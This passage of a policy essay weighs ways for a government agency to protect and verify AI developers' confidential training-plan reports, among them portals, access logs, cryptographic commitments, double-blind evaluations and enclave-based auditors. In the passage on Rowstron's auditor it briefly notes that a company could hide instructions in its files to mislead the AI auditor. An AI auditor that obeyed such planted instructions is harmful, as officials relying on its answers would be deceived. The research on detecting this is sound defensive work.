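Several commenters preferred an encrypted portal to the email address BIS proposed. A portal would keep reports out of officials' inboxes and make it harder to trick companies with false questionnaires, because a company could log in and check whether the agency had asked the questions. It would not stop a thief from using an official's password or an official from downloading the file. A portal would hinder oversight little. Charnock and colleagues point out that auditors in other industries routinely use encrypted transfers and secure document platforms.

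A classified network would keep out many more attackers and limit access to vetted staff. It would also exclude testers and state officials without clearances, and perhaps the developer's own engineers, who might be the only people able to spot a mistake in the agency's copy. Excluding them is reasonable for the contents of MIRI's highest tier but harder to justify for a date. A clearance also does not stop its holder from misusing what they read. Prosecutors allege that the soldier who bet on the raid in Venezuela did this.

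Agencies can give access to named people instead of whole departments. If a plan leaks, investigators then have a short list of people to interview, and a political adviser who wants to read the plan has to ask to be added to the list. O'Brien and colleagues propose a way to limit sharing between agencies, in which one government coordinator would receive reports of dangerous capabilities and pass only the noteworthy ones to the agencies that could respond. Officials working on biological defence might then never see a report about hacking. However, the coordinator would hold every report, which would make it the best target for a thief. It might also fail to pass on a report whose importance only a specialist would recognise.

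A log of who opened each report helps officials notice an intruder and deters staff who know that someone will check it. Developers would find the log more convincing if they could inspect it. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that users can inspect, though it was built for a different purpose. The system runs an AI service inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose hardware stops even the computer's owner from reading the data inside. Before any of a user's data leaves the enclave, the system records what is leaving, who will receive it and the stated reason. The user can read the record, and the operator cannot secretly change or delete it. Keeping the log made tasks take only about 0.5% longer in a test where AI agents often contacted outside services.

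A government version could show a developer that a Treasury official opened its plan on 3 June and gave scheduling a test as the reason. It would not show whether that reason was true or what the official did next, and Shiina and colleagues say their system does not cover later use of the data. A log of the exact contents viewed would also create another copy of the plan, so an agency would do better to record only which document the official opened. Oversight could suffer if a company learned from the log that investigators had started reading its old reports. An agency could delay showing those entries if someone independent approved the delay.

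Individually marked copies help trace a leak afterwards. If a report contains five phrases that can each be worded in two ways, the agency can produce 32 different copies and give one to each reader. If a newspaper quotes the report or a copy turns up online, the agency might be able to identify the source from the wording. This works against someone who passes on a whole document, but not against someone who mentions that training starts in September. The agency could vary the dates too, but its staff would be planning from false information, and two officials who compared copies would notice that the dates differed.

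Setting dates for deleting reported plans limits what an intruder can find. An agency could delete the exact start date of training once training begins, and most of the remaining plan once the developer releases or abandons the model. A thief would then find current plans but no archive showing how each company's plans had changed over the years. Officials would lose that archive too, and they might want it to check whether a company's past forecasts were accurate. Federal law lets US agencies destroy records only under schedules approved by the National Archives, so they should get a schedule approved before the first report arrives.

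If these protections fail, the developer needs to know quickly so it can move the start date, use a different cluster or warn its staff to expect questions asked under false pretenses. A rule could require the agency to notify the developer within 72 hours of finding signs that someone had copied its plan. By comparison, CISA took about five months to hold its first briefing for chemical companies. The rule might let a senior official approve a short delay, because investigators sometimes want to watch an intruder without revealing that they have noticed. The rule would not help if the agency never discovered the theft.

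### Rules for chemical, nuclear and infrastructure secrets

The United States already has special rules for some unclassified information that would help an attacker. The table compares three schemes, all of which protect the information from FOIA requests.

| | Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information | Safeguards Information | Protected Critical Infrastructure Information |
|---|---|---|---|
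| What it covers | Security assessments and plans of high-risk chemical plants | Security measures for nuclear sites and materials | Security information that companies volunteer about critical infrastructure |
| Who may read it | Trained people who need to know | People who need to know and have passed a background check, usually with fingerprints | Trained government staff and contractors who need to know |
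| Notable protection | Courts treat it as classified in enforcement cases | Locked storage and strict limits on networked computers | Officials may not use it for regulation, and nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent |
| Gap for a training plan | The chemical programme lapsed in 2023 | It covers security, not schedules | It excludes compulsory reports, and a start date may not count as security information |

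The nuclear rules would be the best template for protecting descriptions of how a developer guards its clusters and model weights. They set out how to store the information, and they apply to anyone who obtains it, including people outside government. They would be excessive for a report that gave only a calendar quarter and a range of compute.

The infrastructure scheme comes closest to preventing misuse, and it still lets the government act on facts it obtains independently. A version for AI would need an exception for serious threats to the public, because a developer's warning about its own model may be the only evidence officials have. It would also have to cover compulsory reports, or developers who are required to report would have less protection than those who volunteer.

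*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compared seven US security regimes, including nuclear, chemical and health care ones. It identified four elements that such regimes need: capable leadership, security requirements, compliance checks and means of enforcement. Regimes that neglected any of these had more gaps in security. The study is about company security, but the same test works for agencies that hold companies' reports. Section 705(d) lacks security requirements, and Article 78 of the EU AI Act lacks a compliance check that developers can see. An agency could let an outside inspector test its defences each year and tell developers the result.

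### Leaving the plan with the developer

Officials do not always need their own copy of a developer's plan. An inspector could read the full plan at the developer's office and report back only a conclusion, such as that the company's forecast fits its compute or that its security is good enough. Hackers who broke into the agency would then find only that conclusion, and other agencies could not get the plan from it.

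The inspector would still remember the date and would probably write it down. Those notes are government records, which someone could request or steal, so the agency would need rules about what an inspector may take away. Visits also cost more than forms. Visiting fifteen companies once a quarter would mean 60 visits a year by people who understood both AI and security. An inspector who saw one plan at a time could not easily compare companies, and a developer could prepare a special version of its plan for the visit.

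Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem, because a country that lets them confirm that an object is a warhead doesn't want them to learn its design. Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes CIVET, which analyses detector readings from a warhead and shows the inspectors only whether the warhead passes. The hardware is simple enough for both sides to examine. A similar device at a developer's office could check whether a planned run was below an agreed limit. It could run only checks that both sides had agreed on in advance, so it would be a poor way to discover a danger nobody had thought of.

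Oral briefings are more flexible, because a company could explain why it expects an unusually large jump in capability and answer officials' follow-up questions without handing over a document. But listeners remember things differently, a problem that companies already have with the White House's testing framework. If the company later described its forecast differently, officials would struggle to prove that its account had changed.

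### Committing to a plan without revealing it

A cryptographic commitment would give officials that proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a commitment as a short fingerprint of data. Once the commitment is made, the owner cannot change the data without detection, but can reveal chosen parts and show that they match the fingerprint.

A developer can run a document through a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short code, often 64 characters long. The developer sends the agency the code and keeps the document. Changing one character of the document produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same code.

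Hashing only a run's start date would be a serious mistake, because a thief who stole the hash could easily work out the date. Suppose a developer sends the hash on 30 June 2027 and everyone knows the run will start within six months. The thief could hash all 184 dates from 1 July to 31 December and see which one matches.

Adding more fields to the document does not help enough. Combining 184 start dates, 200 possible lengths, 90 compute figures and 20 clusters gives about 66 million possibilities. An ordinary laptop can compute millions of hashes per second, so it could try them all in under a minute.

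The developer therefore has to add a long random number before hashing:

code = hash(random number, plan)

If the number has 256 random bits, there are about 10^77 possibilities for each date, far too many for any computer to try. The developer keeps the number secret until it reveals the plan. The agency then hashes the number and the plan together and checks that the result matches the code it received in June. The developer needs a new number for each commitment, because if two plans shared a number, revealing it for one would let a thief guess the other. If the developer loses the number, it can no longer prove what it planned.

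The developer could also cheat by sending 184 commitments, one for each possible date, and later revealing only the one that turned out to be right. The agency can prevent this by accepting only one commitment per reporting period and requiring the developer to reveal all of them eventually. Separate commitments for the date, the compute and the forecast would let the developer reveal one without the others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites related work from arms control on a "cryptographic escrow", in which a country commits to a full declaration and reveals it step by step.

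A commitment is useful later, as proof of what the developer had planned, but it gives no early warning. An agency that holds only a code cannot book testers, prepare for a new hacking capability or object to a dangerous run.

A commitment is therefore most useful alongside the coarser report. In the example, the developer could tell officials in July 2027 that a run of between 10^27 and 10^28 operations would start that quarter, and send a commitment to the exact plan and its own internal forecast. After the release, it would reveal both, and officials could check whether the date and compute fell within the ranges it had given and whether it had privately expected more than it told them. A company that had predicted too little could not falsely claim that the model had surprised it, unless it had kept a false forecast from the start.

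Commitments also reduce what an agency loses by deleting a plan. Once the agency no longer needed a detailed plan, it could delete the document and keep the code. If a dispute arose two years later, the developer could produce the plan and the agency could use the code to confirm that nobody had altered it. This works only if the developer still has the document and is legally required to hand it over.

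### What researchers have built and tested

A commitment shows only that a document has not changed, even if what it says is false. A developer could commit to a run of 10^27 operations and then carry out one ten times as large. Researchers are working on ways to check such claims without revealing the developer's secrets, and some of their systems already work on a small scale.

Double-blind evaluation is the method closest to ordinary government work. Normally, either the developer gives testers its model or the testers show the developer their questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial that avoided both. Google DeepMind put a Gemini Flash-Lite model in a secure enclave, and outside testers sent their confidential questions there. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary,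 frontier-class AI model*, the evaluation organisation AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran tests this way. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their questions or the model's answers. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. NIST plans to use the same software, PySyft, in its work with OpenMined.

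This would let an agency test a model without storing it, which removes the most valuable thing a thief could take. It would not hide the schedule, because the testers have to know when the model will be ready.

In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) tested a system in which an AI auditor inside a secure enclave reads a company's private files and answers an outsider's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Rowstron, who works at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, tried it on the software behind 21 computer science papers, and it could tell whether software matched a paper. The system could be used on plans as well as models. For example, an official could ask whether a company's internal forecast matched its report.

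Rowstron limits the outsider to about 40 questions. Each answer reveals at most two bits of information, so a session reveals no more than about 80 bits. That is far too little to reconstruct a large program, but enough to reveal a start date. An official could find one date among 184 with eight yes-or-no questions by asking whether training starts before a given day and halving the range each time. Rowstron warns about this kind of search. For a training plan, the developer and the agency would have to agree on the questions themselves as well as their number. A company could also hide instructions in its files to mislead the AI auditor. Rowstron relies on a permanent record of what the auditor read to expose this afterwards.

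Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system that records each step of a training run and repeats some steps at random to catch cheating. It produces a certificate that lets an outsider check whether the run used particular data, without learning the training method. A developer could use such a certificate to show that it had kept dangerous biological data out of a model, instead of giving the government a description of its whole dataset. They tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and in their largest test it increased training time by at most 19%. The five-trillion-parameter model that would fit the example run is 2,500 times the size of the largest model they tested.

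Zero-knowledge proofs offer stronger guarantees. They let a company prove mathematically that it carried out a particular computation without revealing the private parts. Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one takes much longer. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of fine-tuning, a limited form of further training, takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving the whole 145-day example run on the same hardware would take almost 400 years. A company could prove a small random sample of steps much sooner, but the sample would support a weaker claim.

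Secure enclaves are much faster, but they also have trouble with very large runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that they suit tasks on a single chip better than full frontier training runs, which use many thousands of chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, adds that enclaves give limited protection against skilled attackers with physical access to the hardware, and that users have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

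Some designs avoid that trust, but nobody has built them yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. The developer would keep the data. An auditor would hold only the hashes and could later require random samples to be checked in a secure facility. If a company had misreported one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 samples would give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The researchers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. An agency with such a device could ask for less information in advance, because it could catch a false report afterwards.

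The checks could also stay private. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests testing whether a model's performance during training improves in line with scaling laws, and running the tests on technology that protects the developer's secrets. Belfield wanted officials to make a similar check on forecasts, but with this method they would see only whether the run had passed.

For advance reports, the most useful tool would be a way for a company to prove that a run's compute stayed within its reported band without revealing the exact figure. According to the workshop account, research groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are trying to extend zero-knowledge proofs to do this. More broadly, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years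 if they made a serious effort. Until then, an agency that wants to check a developer's compute will have to ask for the records or send someone to read them.
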